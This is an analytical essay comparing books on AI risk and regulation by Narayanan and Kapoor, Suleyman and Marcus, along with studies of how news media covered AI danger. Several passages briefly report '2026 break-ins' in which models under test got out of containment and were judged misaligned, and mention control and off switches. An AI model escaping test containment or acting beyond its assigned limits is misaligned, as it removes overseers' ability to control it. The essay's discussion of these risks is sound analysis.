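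A simple formula did almost as well using the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus one measurement at age nine that was closely related to the outcome. Many of the teams' complex models did worse. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than the best of them were to the actual outcomes, so another clever method would probably not have helped much. For evictions and job losses, most of the models' errors involved families that had been through one, the same families a welfare agency would want to find.

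Salganik and colleagues note that the result covers six outcomes in one study, and that other outcomes or data might be easier to predict. The data had no genetic or geographic information. About 2,100 families is also a very small training set for machine learning, so the Challenge cannot show that a system trained on millions of records would fail. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who sells such a system. The organisers recommend comparing any complex model with a simple one, and with expert judgement, before using it on people.

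COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, can draw on 137 facts about a person. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that it was right about 65% of the time, and that a formula using only age and previous convictions did just as well. A court that still prefers a formula with this accuracy to a tired judge could use the simple one, which a defendant can read and dispute. This would remove the opacity that O'Neil complained about.

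### Why not start with extinction?

*AI Snake Oil* also has a chapter on whether advanced AI could wipe people out. Narayanan and Kapoor do not call this impossible, but they argue that it should not dominate policy and that people who use AI to do harm are a nearer danger than AI acting for itself. They also do not think developers can solve misuse by changing the model itself. In the subtitle of one of their essays, they compare the attempt to making "a computer that can't be used for bad things". They would rather strengthen whatever an attacker is likely to target, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do.

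Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Nobody has a record of extinctions caused by AI or a tested theory of them. In a July 2024 essay, they concluded that these estimates were too unreliable to guide policy and made speculation look precise.

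Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages: new methods, useful products, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work and law, which takes decades. In a conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) recalled that factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric one. They had to redesign the whole factory around the new source of power, which took about 40 years.

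On this view, a machine cannot gain great power just by improving its own design, because most limits on its power lie outside the machine. A program might invent a cancer drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to test it on patients. People would have many chances to notice a problem and intervene. Bostrom would answer that a superintelligence might get around such limits by persuading people, hacking or making money. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can refuse to give a system that much authority. They also consider drastic controls harmful if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

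### The quarrel over attention

Buolamwini goes further in *Unmasking AI*, arguing that warnings of hypothetical catastrophe divert money and lawmakers' attention from people whom AI has already harmed. She adds that companies which claim to fear their own products could simply not release them. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and suggested that such talk helped technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation. Gebru has also called such talk a diversion.

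In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price replied to the editorial. Price, a former academic director of the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, argues that governments can address both kinds of danger, and that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price treats that rate as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to humanity. He accepts that estimates for AI are rough, but so were those for the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold.

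Price and *AI Snake Oil* partly address different questions. His principle is a good reason to study extinction even if the probability is low and uncertain. But it does not determine which measures a government should take, and some measures might themselves cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the numbers are a better argument against a costly ban than against funding research.

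To check the accusation of distraction, Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that politicians had neglected present harms, and they found several counterexamples. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Interest in AI ethics, and funding for groups that work on it, had grown or held steady. These examples show that concern about extinction did not crowd out everything else, but not how much more would have happened without it. A later survey experiment on the public avoided this weakness.

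Swoboda and colleagues also criticise Buolamwini for discussing lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing between them. Her wording is loose, but that doesn't undermine her point that an algorithm can ruin or end a life without being superintelligent.

The dispute was still going in 2026, when Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that safety fears had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that September. One of the triggers Sinha names is a real security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By then, loss of control was no longer only a future worry, which makes it harder to divide the two camps by whether they focus on present or future harm.

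### A bestseller and a more famous essay

*Nature* named *AI Snake Oil* one of its ten best books of 2024. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, calls it a bestseller, and Random House has called *Unmasking AI* one too, but neither gives a sales figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay seems to have reached more people than their book. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe the essay as the most influential thing either had done. They renamed their newsletter after it, and the newsletter has more than 75,000 readers, according to Narayanan's conference biography. The Ezra Klein Show, a *New York Times* podcast, interviewed Narayanan about the essay in *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). Thompson (2026) made "Is artificial intelligence normal?" the central question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

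Critics on opposite sides have objected to the word "normal". Watters, who writes about education technology, rejects it, while *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. The legal review site Jotwell points out that the essay's case against drastic measures does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

### The forecasts by late 2026

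Narayanan and Kapoor have made a few testable predictions. In 2025 they wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, the reviewer of Russell's book, objected that there was no reason evolution would have made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people's ability depends more on training and tools, including AI, than on biology. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best programs on the site Metaculus. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points per question. The prediction has held so far, but it may soon fail if that trend continues.

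In his July 2026 lecture, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great creative leaps of science, in which someone connects two seemingly unrelated fields, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Four months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge supplied the starting point, which gives Narayanan some support, but "nowhere close" was too strong given Claude's share in the proof.

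Narayanan expected AI to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as proofs, and more slowly at tasks that need judgement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this on two unpublished research papers. They gave AI agents each paper's main question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the original researchers to review the results. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, report that the agents dropped promising ideas after weak tests and stopped with more than half their budget unspent. They also acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, that reviewers may prefer their own approach, and that their well-known opinions as researchers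 could have influenced the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about control has held up worst, because control was harder in practice than they implied. In a 2025 essay, they wrote that keeping AI under control without first giving it the right values "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Keeping a model off the internet during tests is the kind of external control they recommend, but even Anthropic failed to do it in the break-ins of 2026.

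Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis has also changed. Their June 2024 essay was subtitled "Scaling will run out", meaning that developers could not keep improving models just by making them bigger. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected capabilities "to continue improving quickly" and were founding an institute to study how society should adapt. They still expect society to change slowly, over decades, and two years is too short a time to prove that forecast wrong.

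This progress doesn't bear directly on the central claim of *AI Snake Oil*, because the best-known advances since 2024 have been in systems that write, calculate and act. A model proving a theorem has all the information it needs, whereas a program predicting how a nine-year-old will be doing at fifteen has no data on the accidents and choices of the next six years.

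## Suleyman and Marcus (2023 and 2024): government action as the remedy

Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (Crown, September 2023) and Gary Marcus's *Taming Silicon Valley* (MIT Press, September 2024) both end with a programme for governments, with ten steps from Suleyman and eleven demands from Marcus. The lists overlap a good deal, although they disagree about the technology. Suleyman expects AI to become so powerful and cheap that small groups could threaten states. Marcus thinks that it is unreliable and that the companies selling it have too much influence over the politicians who should restrain them.

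### Why containment is hard

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and was running the start-up Inflection AI when his book appeared. He writes about AI together with synthetic biology, the design of new or altered organisms. In a passage reprinted in Rowe's *From the Page* (2025), Suleyman defines containment as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies".

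Inventors seldom foresee what people will do with an invention. Edison wanted the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity, and was horrified when most of them just wanted music. Suleyman thinks four features make the new technologies harder to contain than earlier ones:

- **Asymmetry.** A few people with a laptop or a small laboratory could do damage that once took an army.
- **Hyper-evolution.** The technologies improve faster than governments can write rules for them.
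- **Omni-use.** One tool has countless uses. A program that searches for medicines can also search for poisons, so a ban on the tool would stop both.
- **Autonomy.** A system can act without a person approving each step, and may eventually do its own research and development.

Publishers Weekly's review of *The Coming Wave* cites Suleyman's example of a single system controlling all the driverless vehicles in a territory. One fault or one hacker could affect them all at once.

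These features produce the book's central dilemma, which is that a state risks catastrophe if it watches too little and becomes a dystopia if it watches everyone. To be sure that nobody in a city is growing a dangerous virus, for example, the police would have to know what is happening in every room with the right equipment. College of Europe's catalogue description, *The coming wave*, mentions the "narrow path" that Suleyman hopes to find between catastrophe and dystopia. One of Tegmark's twelve futures was a surveillance state that prevents superintelligence, but Suleyman thinks much weaker technology could tempt governments to build such a state.

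Suleyman uses "pessimism aversion" to mean people's habit of turning away from conclusions that frighten them. He accuses his own industry of it, along with people who assume good regulation will be enough because it worked for cars, planes and medicines. In a passage quoted in Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI*, he calls that belief "the classic pessimism-averse answer". The idea is useful but a little too convenient, since an author can use it to explain away the views of anyone less worried than he is.

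Suleyman fears misuse much more than loss of control. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (Wiblin, 2023), an interview for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he called the "obsession with superintelligence" a distraction that had put off policymakers, who had barely heard of human-level AI but knew all about paperclips. He thought AI that pursued its own agenda might become a legitimate concern in eight to twelve years. Anthropic judged its models' behaviour in the break-ins of 2026, only three years after the interview, to be misaligned. Those models were pursuing tasks that people had set, so the incidents do not quite match what he had in mind, but his timetable now looks too long.

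### Ten steps

Suleyman arranges his steps in widening circles, from engineers to the general public:

1. **Technical safety.** Governments fund an "Apollo program" for AI and biological safety, companies spend a legal minimum of their research budgets on it, and every system has an off switch.
2. **Audits.** Outsiders inspect systems and attack them to find weaknesses.
3. **Choke points.** Governments use the small number of companies that make advanced chips to slow development.
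4. **Makers.** Critics help to build the technology, and developers take responsibility for proving it safe.
5. **Businesses.** New kinds of company combine profit with a social purpose.
6. **Government.** States build technology themselves, license the most advanced systems and tax automation.
7. **Alliances.** Countries agree on something like the nuclear treaties, with an AI Audit Authority to monitor developments.
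8. **Culture.** Laboratories admit their failures and share what they learn.
9. **Movements.** The public demands all this.
10. **Coherence.** The other nine steps support one another.

In *AI's Wave*, a review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Mitcham and Fuchs found many of these proposals naive. The Apollo engineers had a definite goal and knew when they had reached it, but Mitcham and Fuchs compare AI safety to ending poverty, where people disagree about what the problem is and any solution changes it. They also noticed how often Suleyman writes that "we" must act. He admits that no such "we" exists and proposes to build one, but the ninth step does not explain how. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* was more favorable and found the steps generally sensible. Sensible steps can still be very hard to carry out, especially when the last one is that all the others must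 fit together.

### Marcus on the products and their sellers

In *We can't trust the fox to guard the henhouse*, Marcus says he wrote his book "with urgency, in rage and in fear". He had left a 2023 Senate hearing believing that Washington wanted to act. He lost that confidence as the White House and Senate leaders kept inviting technology executives to meetings and leaving out independent scientists.

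Most of the dangers Marcus describes in *Taming Silicon Valley* were already happening. Hendrix (2024) interviewed him about several of them in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*. Galactica, a language model from Meta, had generated a claim that Elon Musk was in a fatal car crash in 2018. Daily news coverage showed that Musk was alive, but the model had no step for checking its output against the evidence. A machine that produces fluent text whether or not it is true is also useful to anyone who wants to deceive people cheaply. Criminals were cloning voices to fake kidnappings, and teenagers were making fake nude pictures of girls they knew.

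Marcus had also found that a program asked to draw an Italian plumber would produce Nintendo's character Mario. The user had not asked for a copy and might not recognise one if the original were less famous. The program could not identify its source because training breaks pictures and text into statistical fragments. Chatbots can now search the web and cite the pages they find, which helps with questions of fact, but they still cannot identify which training texts shaped an answer.

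Marcus compares the companies to factories that dump chemicals in a river and leave everyone else to clean up. Economists call a cost imposed on others a negative externality. Marcus proposes making the companies pay that cost, and much of the book explains why they have not had to.

An extract from the book, *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (Marcus, 2024), describes their methods. They promise too much, knowing that few journalists will check later. They publish misleading demonstrations, such as a Google video of December 2023 in which its Gemini model seemed to comment on drawings as someone made them. Google had assembled the video from still pictures and added the voice afterwards. They also warn that China will get ahead, and they play down harm. For example, Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, said in May 2023 that governments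 should wait until someone had suffered at least a thousand dollars' worth of damage.

Marcus is most suspicious of executives who warn of extinction. Like Buolamwini, he argues that such warnings distract from present harms, and he adds that they make the companies' products sound powerful. His evidence is that dozens of technology leaders signed a warning in May 2023 and none of them appeared to slow down. That is a good reason to doubt their resolve, but it doesn't show that they were insincere, since someone can believe in a danger and still not want to fall behind competitors. In 2026 OpenAI did briefly pause training its most capable models, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Marcus's examples of hype are much better documented than the motives he infers from them.

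Each of Marcus's eleven demands has its own chapter, according to the library catalogue EconBiz: data rights, privacy, transparency, liability, AI literacy, independent oversight, oversight in several layers, incentives for good AI, a government agency, international governance, and research into trustworthy AI. He told Hendrix that the agency was the most useful thing Congress could create, because senators cannot write a new law for every model. Senators already leave the study of each new medicine's trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

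### The two programmes side by side

| Aim | Suleyman's means | Marcus's means | Who must act | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch dangerous systems | Audits, and licences for the most advanced systems | Tests of risks and benefits before wide release, with independent scientists involved | Legislatures and regulators | Which result should stop a release |
| Make companies bear costs | Tax on automation | Product liability and cash penalties | Legislatures and courts | How a victim would trace a fake to one company's system |
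| Put pressure on developers | Limits on advanced chips | Consumer boycott | Governments that control chip exports; consumers | When the pressure should end |
| Make the technology safer | Apollo-style research programme | Public research into other kinds of AI; tax incentives | Governments and companies | How anyone would know that it had worked |
| Give the state expertise | Governments that build technology themselves | A permanent agency like the FDA | Legislatures | How to keep engineers whom companies pay far more |
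| Bind other countries | Treaty and AI Audit Authority | A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency | Rival governments | Why a country that expects to win would admit inspectors |

Marcus also wants Congress to end Section 230, as The New York Review of Books reports. The law protects websites from liability for what their users post, and it might protect AI companies too.

Both books make a strong case that companies will not restrain themselves. Suleyman and Marcus rely mostly on comparisons to argue that their proposed rules would work. In The Deep View's *Gary Marcus on fighting for a positive AI future*, Marcus points out that drug companies did not give up when the FDA began to regulate them, and that seat-belt rules encouraged innovation. These examples are a good answer to people who say that regulation would kill the industry, but they are less helpful on whether a regulator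 could recognise a dangerous model. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's trials of a drug against a stated illness, whereas people use one language model to write poems, plan attacks and check contracts. Suleyman's point about omni-use is therefore an objection to Marcus's favourite comparison, the FDA.

Liability has a similar gap, because a victim would have difficulty proving harm in court. Marcus says that harm from AI is hard to prove because nobody can track who makes disinformation with freely available software, and that companies find this convenient. His demand for tests before release would also have done little to prevent the break-ins of 2026, because they happened during tests.

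Suleyman's history includes a more hopeful precedent than his argument might suggest. He cites the refrigerator chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as an example of unintended harm, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and largely did. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Advanced chips also come from very few companies. But there is no harmless substitute for a powerful AI model, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. The best published models are now Chinese, so an American licence would not cover them.

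Suleyman is open about the weakness of his case. He spends three quarters of the book arguing that containment is not possible, and the title of the next chapter, "Containment Must Be Possible", states a need. Air University's review, *The Coming Wave*, criticized him for proposing measures he himself considers unrealistic and for overstating the threat. Marcus told Hendrix that he had not written his book assuming he would win.

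### Selling what one warns against

While Suleyman was calling for ways to buy time, his company was building one of the world's largest supercomputers. He expected to train models 10 to 100 times larger than the leading ones within 18 months. In its review of *The Coming Wave*, Kirkus Reviews acknowledged that Suleyman might seem an odd person to write about AI's dangers, but attributed his fear to his expertise.

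Wiblin asked whether Inflection was speeding up the race, and Suleyman gave three answers. He thought the main danger was the spread of powerful models to everyone, and did not consider training one dangerous in itself. He said other companies would build such models whether or not he took part. He also said he could influence the rules by taking part, as he had when Inflection and six other companies accepted voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023.

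A reader who commented on the interview objected that a company also spreads power when it lets the public use its model over the internet. The reader added that a chief executive who wanted to reduce the risk would at least try to arrange a slowdown among the four or five leading companies before calling it hopeless. The second objection is stronger, because any of those companies could say that its own withdrawal would make no difference, and if they all reason this way, none of them slows down. Suleyman promised to step back from self-improving and autonomous systems when necessary, but he didn't say how he would decide when that was.

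In March 2024, six months after the book came out, Microsoft hired Suleyman to run its consumer AI business and took on most of Inflection's staff. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must consider the public interest as well as profit. That structure is close to what his fifth step recommends, but it did not prevent the founder and his team from moving to Microsoft. In November 2025 he announced a superintelligence team there, which he said would build "humanist" systems that stay within set limits, rather than an unlimited and highly autonomous machine. He had earlier called superintelligence a distraction, though he could reply that he had wanted limits all along.

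An author's financial interest is a reason to look at who would gain from each proposal, though it does not make an argument wrong. Outside audits and a tax on automation would cost Microsoft money, so Suleyman's support for them is fairly convincing, but licences and limits on freely downloadable models could protect Microsoft from cheaper competitors. Michael Rosen, in the Washington Free Beacon's *AI in the Crosshairs*, complains that the large AI companies in general seek regulation to keep smaller rivals out.

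Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, also has interests at stake. His eleventh demand would direct public money towards alternatives such as the hybrid systems he has long favoured. He is giving the book's profits to charity, but he still has an interest in being proved right. Kai-Fu Lee's position was closer to Suleyman's, because he invested in China while forecasting its success. Rosen, who prefers guidelines written by industry associations to a new agency, was about to publish his own book on AI policy.

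### Prizes and reviews

The bookseller Porchlight Book Company's page for Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* calls it a *New York Times* bestseller but gives no sales figure. Somers's *Financial Times Book of the Year Shortlist* (2023) lists it among the six titles shortlisted for the *Financial Times* business book prize. The prize went to Amy Edmondson's book about learning from failure, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Why Learning to Fail Can Teach Us to Thrive* (2023).

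I know of no comparable listing for Marcus's sales.

According to its distributor, Penguin Random House, the *New Yorker* included *Taming Silicon Valley* among the best books of 2024. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review, as it had Suleyman's book, and stressed Marcus's view that regulation would come only through public pressure.

Jewell, in *Book Commentary*, doubted that the pressure would come. Jewell thought most people had got used to piracy and surveillance, and asked how often anyone had mentioned AI's dangers in the 2024 presidential campaign. That was a fair question then, but AI was a prominent issue in the 2026 midterm elections, as the law firm WilmerHale describes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Rosen's main complaint was that Marcus had not shown that AI fakes did more damage to politics than distortions by human journalists.

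### What governments had done by late 2026

| Proposal | Adopted | Refused, reversed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report the size of new models (Suleyman) | The EU's AI Act requires it above 10²⁵ training calculations | President Biden's order of October 2023 required it above 10²⁶; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Off switch and outside audits (Suleyman) | California's legislature passed both in 2024, in a bill called SB 1047 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
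| Limits on chips (Suleyman) | The United States restricted sales to China from October 2022 | In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of a more powerful chip, Nvidia's H200 |
| Disclosure of training data (Marcus) | The AI Act and a California law, AB 2013, require summaries | Neither requires a full list of works |
| Liability (Marcus) | A new EU directive extends product liability to software sold after 9 December 2026 | The European Commission dropped a separate directive on AI liability in 2025 |
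| A dedicated agency (Marcus) | The European Commission set up an AI Office in 2024 | Congress has created no such agency |

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, twelve days after Marcus's book came out. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but does not require an off switch or an outside audit.

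The European Union has gone furthest towards what Marcus wanted. He had predicted to Hendrix that other countries would act before the United States. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can fine them. But the developers do much of the testing themselves. The Commission had begun exploring such a law by the spring of 2021, so the Act's resemblance to either book is not evidence that the book influenced it.

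Congress has since acted on one of the harms Marcus describes. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Enforcing it doesn't require tracing a fake to the software that made it, because the law applies to the person who publishes the image and the site that hosts it, not to the software's maker.

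American courts have meanwhile begun to test liability under existing law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court did not decide her claims.

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a general licence to build an advanced model. China comes closer, with 2023 rules on generative AI that require companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules also require the chatbot's output to uphold "core socialist values". A government can thus use one procedure both to check a system's safety and to control its output, a danger that Suleyman's narrow path is also meant to avoid.

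## How news coverage carried the books' arguments

Suleyman and Marcus hoped that public pressure would make governments act, but most people never read their books. They could still come across the books' arguments in the news. Several large studies of AI coverage suggest that journalists mostly followed company announcements and dramatic events. Loss of control became a more common theme, but articles tended to mention it vaguely, without the reasoning that Bostrom or Russell had given.

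### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. They kept the roughly 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". For each paragraph, three paid online workers rated how optimistic it was about AI and marked any hopes it expressed and any concerns, such as loss of control or harm to jobs.

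Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if at least one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticked paragraphs did not express the concern. Requiring two votes removed these errors but missed 41% of the real cases. They kept the looser rule because concerns were rare. Loss of control came up only 231 times in 30 years, about eight times a year, so a few articles could noticeably change the figure for any one year.

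Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level, and a computer search of Reddit posts found a similar trend from 2010 to 2015.

Overall AI coverage began to climb steeply in late 2009, almost five years before *Superintelligence* came out. Fast and Horvitz do not claim to know why, but they note that neural networks had recently improved and that the newspaper had run a front-page story about a meeting of computer scientists at Asilomar. Those scientists, whose panel Horvitz co-chaired, had discussed whether to limit research that might lead to loss of control. AI researchers could therefore get this worry onto a front page without a trade book. Bostrom may have added to the later rise, but a 2015 passage that Fast and Horvitz quote attributes the worry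 to "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking".

### Companies set the subject

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) covers AI reporting in five American newspapers from January 2009 to September 2018. The researchers found 2,485 articles, more than half of them in the *New York Times*, and coded a sample of 399. Business was the main topic of 35% of the sample, and science and technology of 24%. Threats from AI were the main topic of 34 articles, or about 9%.

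The articles most often mentioned the technology's shortcomings, job losses and privacy. The first two are close to what Mitchell and Lee wrote about, although both published their books near or after the end of the study. The students also rated how specifically each article described a risk. Articles were fairly specific about misuse and job losses but vaguer about runaway machines and threats to human existence, so a reader could easily have learned that some people feared extinction without learning how they thought it would happen.

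The share of articles that discussed ethics rose from 8.1% in 2017 to 26.8% in 2018. O'Neil's book came out in September 2016, so if it had caused the increase, some of the effect would probably have appeared in 2017. Buolamwini and Gebru published their study of face analysis in 2018, and a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian that March. Either could have contributed, but Chuan and colleagues did not test causes.

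British coverage had a similar bias towards business. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a study by Brennen, Nielsen and a colleague for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other company initiatives, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, as Lee did, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy, as O'Neil did. An author's argument may therefore have been more likely to appear in some newspapers than in others.

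Musk appeared in 12% of the British articles. He had helped publicise Bostrom's book in 2014, but he also ran a car company that used AI, so the figure does not show how many of those articles repeated Bostrom's warning.

Journalists could also draw on an older story about runaway technology. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis, found that the two most common frames in three newspapers and a cable news network were social progress and "Pandora's box/Frankenstein's monster/runaway science". Writers had used the second frame for other technologies long before 2014, so its presence in an article about AI is poor evidence that the journalist had read Bostrom.

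### Before and after ChatGPT

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites and picked out the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

A program then labelled the "semantic frames" in each sentence. A semantic frame, unlike Entman's frames, is the kind of situation a word brings to mind, along with the roles in it. The word "warn", for example, implies a speaker and a message. Ryazanov and colleagues chose the frames related to danger, then took 200 sentences containing them from each period. Two people read these sentences and decided whether AI was the source of the danger, a protection against it, or neither.

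| Measure | Six months before launch | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source (first coder) | 35% | 64% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source (second coder) | 31% | 67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI (first coder) | 13% | 28% |
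| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI (second coder) | 16% | 30.5% |

The coders agreed on more than 75% of the sentences in each period, and both found that the share presenting AI as the danger had roughly doubled. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the rise to particular misuses of AI, such as convincing email fraud and cheating in school exams. The rest came largely from sentences about unspecified "AI risks" or "AI dangers".

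Some of the vague sentences may have been about loss of control, but the share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9%. The number of these articles rose from 15 to 100 because AI coverage overall had grown so much. Based on the percentages in the table, the number of articles with danger frames also rose, from about 300 before the launch to 2,260 after it, mostly because coverage grew.

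The study left out subscription sites, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which are among the most likely to review a serious book. It may have missed some of the books' influence as a result.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024, by which time all twelve books were out. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to sort the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries, after checking its choices against their own on a sample. An article could describe several kinds of harm.

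| Type of harm | Share of American articles | Share of British articles |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental | 37.3% | 36.8% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% |

Failures and dangers of AI systems themselves appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. This category includes both loss of control, which worried Bostrom, and unreliability, which worried Marcus. American outlets on the right tended to write about extinction and loss of control, while those on the left wrote more about weak safeguards. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a 27-country study by the same team, existential risk ranked fifth of six categories. Both studies used the same news database for the same months, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

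### The events of 2023

ChatGPT best explains why coverage grew sixfold that winter. On most of the sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned it by name. Books from 2014 or 2019 came out too early to explain the growth, and *The Coming Wave* and *Unmasking AI* did not come out until the following autumn.

Tegmark's institute next published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) dates the letter to 22 March 2023. Soon afterwards, Harari wrote that new AI tools "threaten the survival of human civilisation".

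*Why They're Worried* (2023), based on interviews with people who signed the letter, credits it with starting a mainstream discussion. It also finds that many signatories did not share the letter's focus on existential risk. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi was much more concerned about present problems, while another signatory, James Koppel, worried most about extinction. Koppel said the aim was to get as many people as possible to agree on "some common ground". As with the institute's 2015 letter, a long list of names made the signatories look more united than they were.

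The letter and the books partly overlap as explanations, because Marcus, Russell and Tegmark all signed the letter. Their books had helped to make them well known, and it would be hard to separate a book's influence from that of its author's other work.

Swoboda and colleagues recount that Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the beginning of May so that he would be free to criticise the company. Hinton had not written a trade book about AI's dangers, but a reporter could explain in one sentence that he had helped to invent the technology and had just resigned from one of the companies selling it. His case shows that a researcher could bring a warning to a huge audience without a book.

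On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Sam Altman signed it. The statement attracted a lot of attention, but it can explain almost none of the increase that Ryazanov and colleagues measured, because their data ended the next day.

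### Looking for the books themselves

None of these studies counted how often articles named the twelve books. The closest measure is the British count of articles that mention Musk. Few studies of public attitudes to AI examine news coverage. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that only 3.2%, or about eight, analysed news media.

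Counting the books' mentions in the news would not be difficult. A researcher could search a news archive for each title and author, set aside reviews and bestseller lists, and check whether mentions lasted beyond the first few months. The count would still miss journalists who used an idea without naming its source. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, gives a possible example. He cites Bostrom for the word "superintelligence" and writes that the idea was "creeping into popular consciousness" through technology news and viral videos. People who picked up the word this way might never have heard of Bostrom.

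### How an author becomes a regular source

Reporters on a deadline need an available expert who can explain the subject clearly. A trade book is evidence that its author knows the subject and can explain it, and the publisher's publicist will usually arrange an interview. The first interviews make the author easier for other reporters to find. When something dramatic happens, they may call the same person about a subject the book hardly covers.

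Kai-Fu Lee partly fits this pattern. His *60 Minutes* interview came four months after his book. But he was already well known from his time at Google and had been making a similar forecast since 2017, so the book only added to his reputation.

Experts who become regular sources can get much more coverage than others. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a 2019 study of American and British news in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Women made up only 6% of the experts. Ryazanov and colleagues also found that sentences about AI contained more quotations and mentions of leaders after ChatGPT's launch, which suggests that demand for people to quote was growing.

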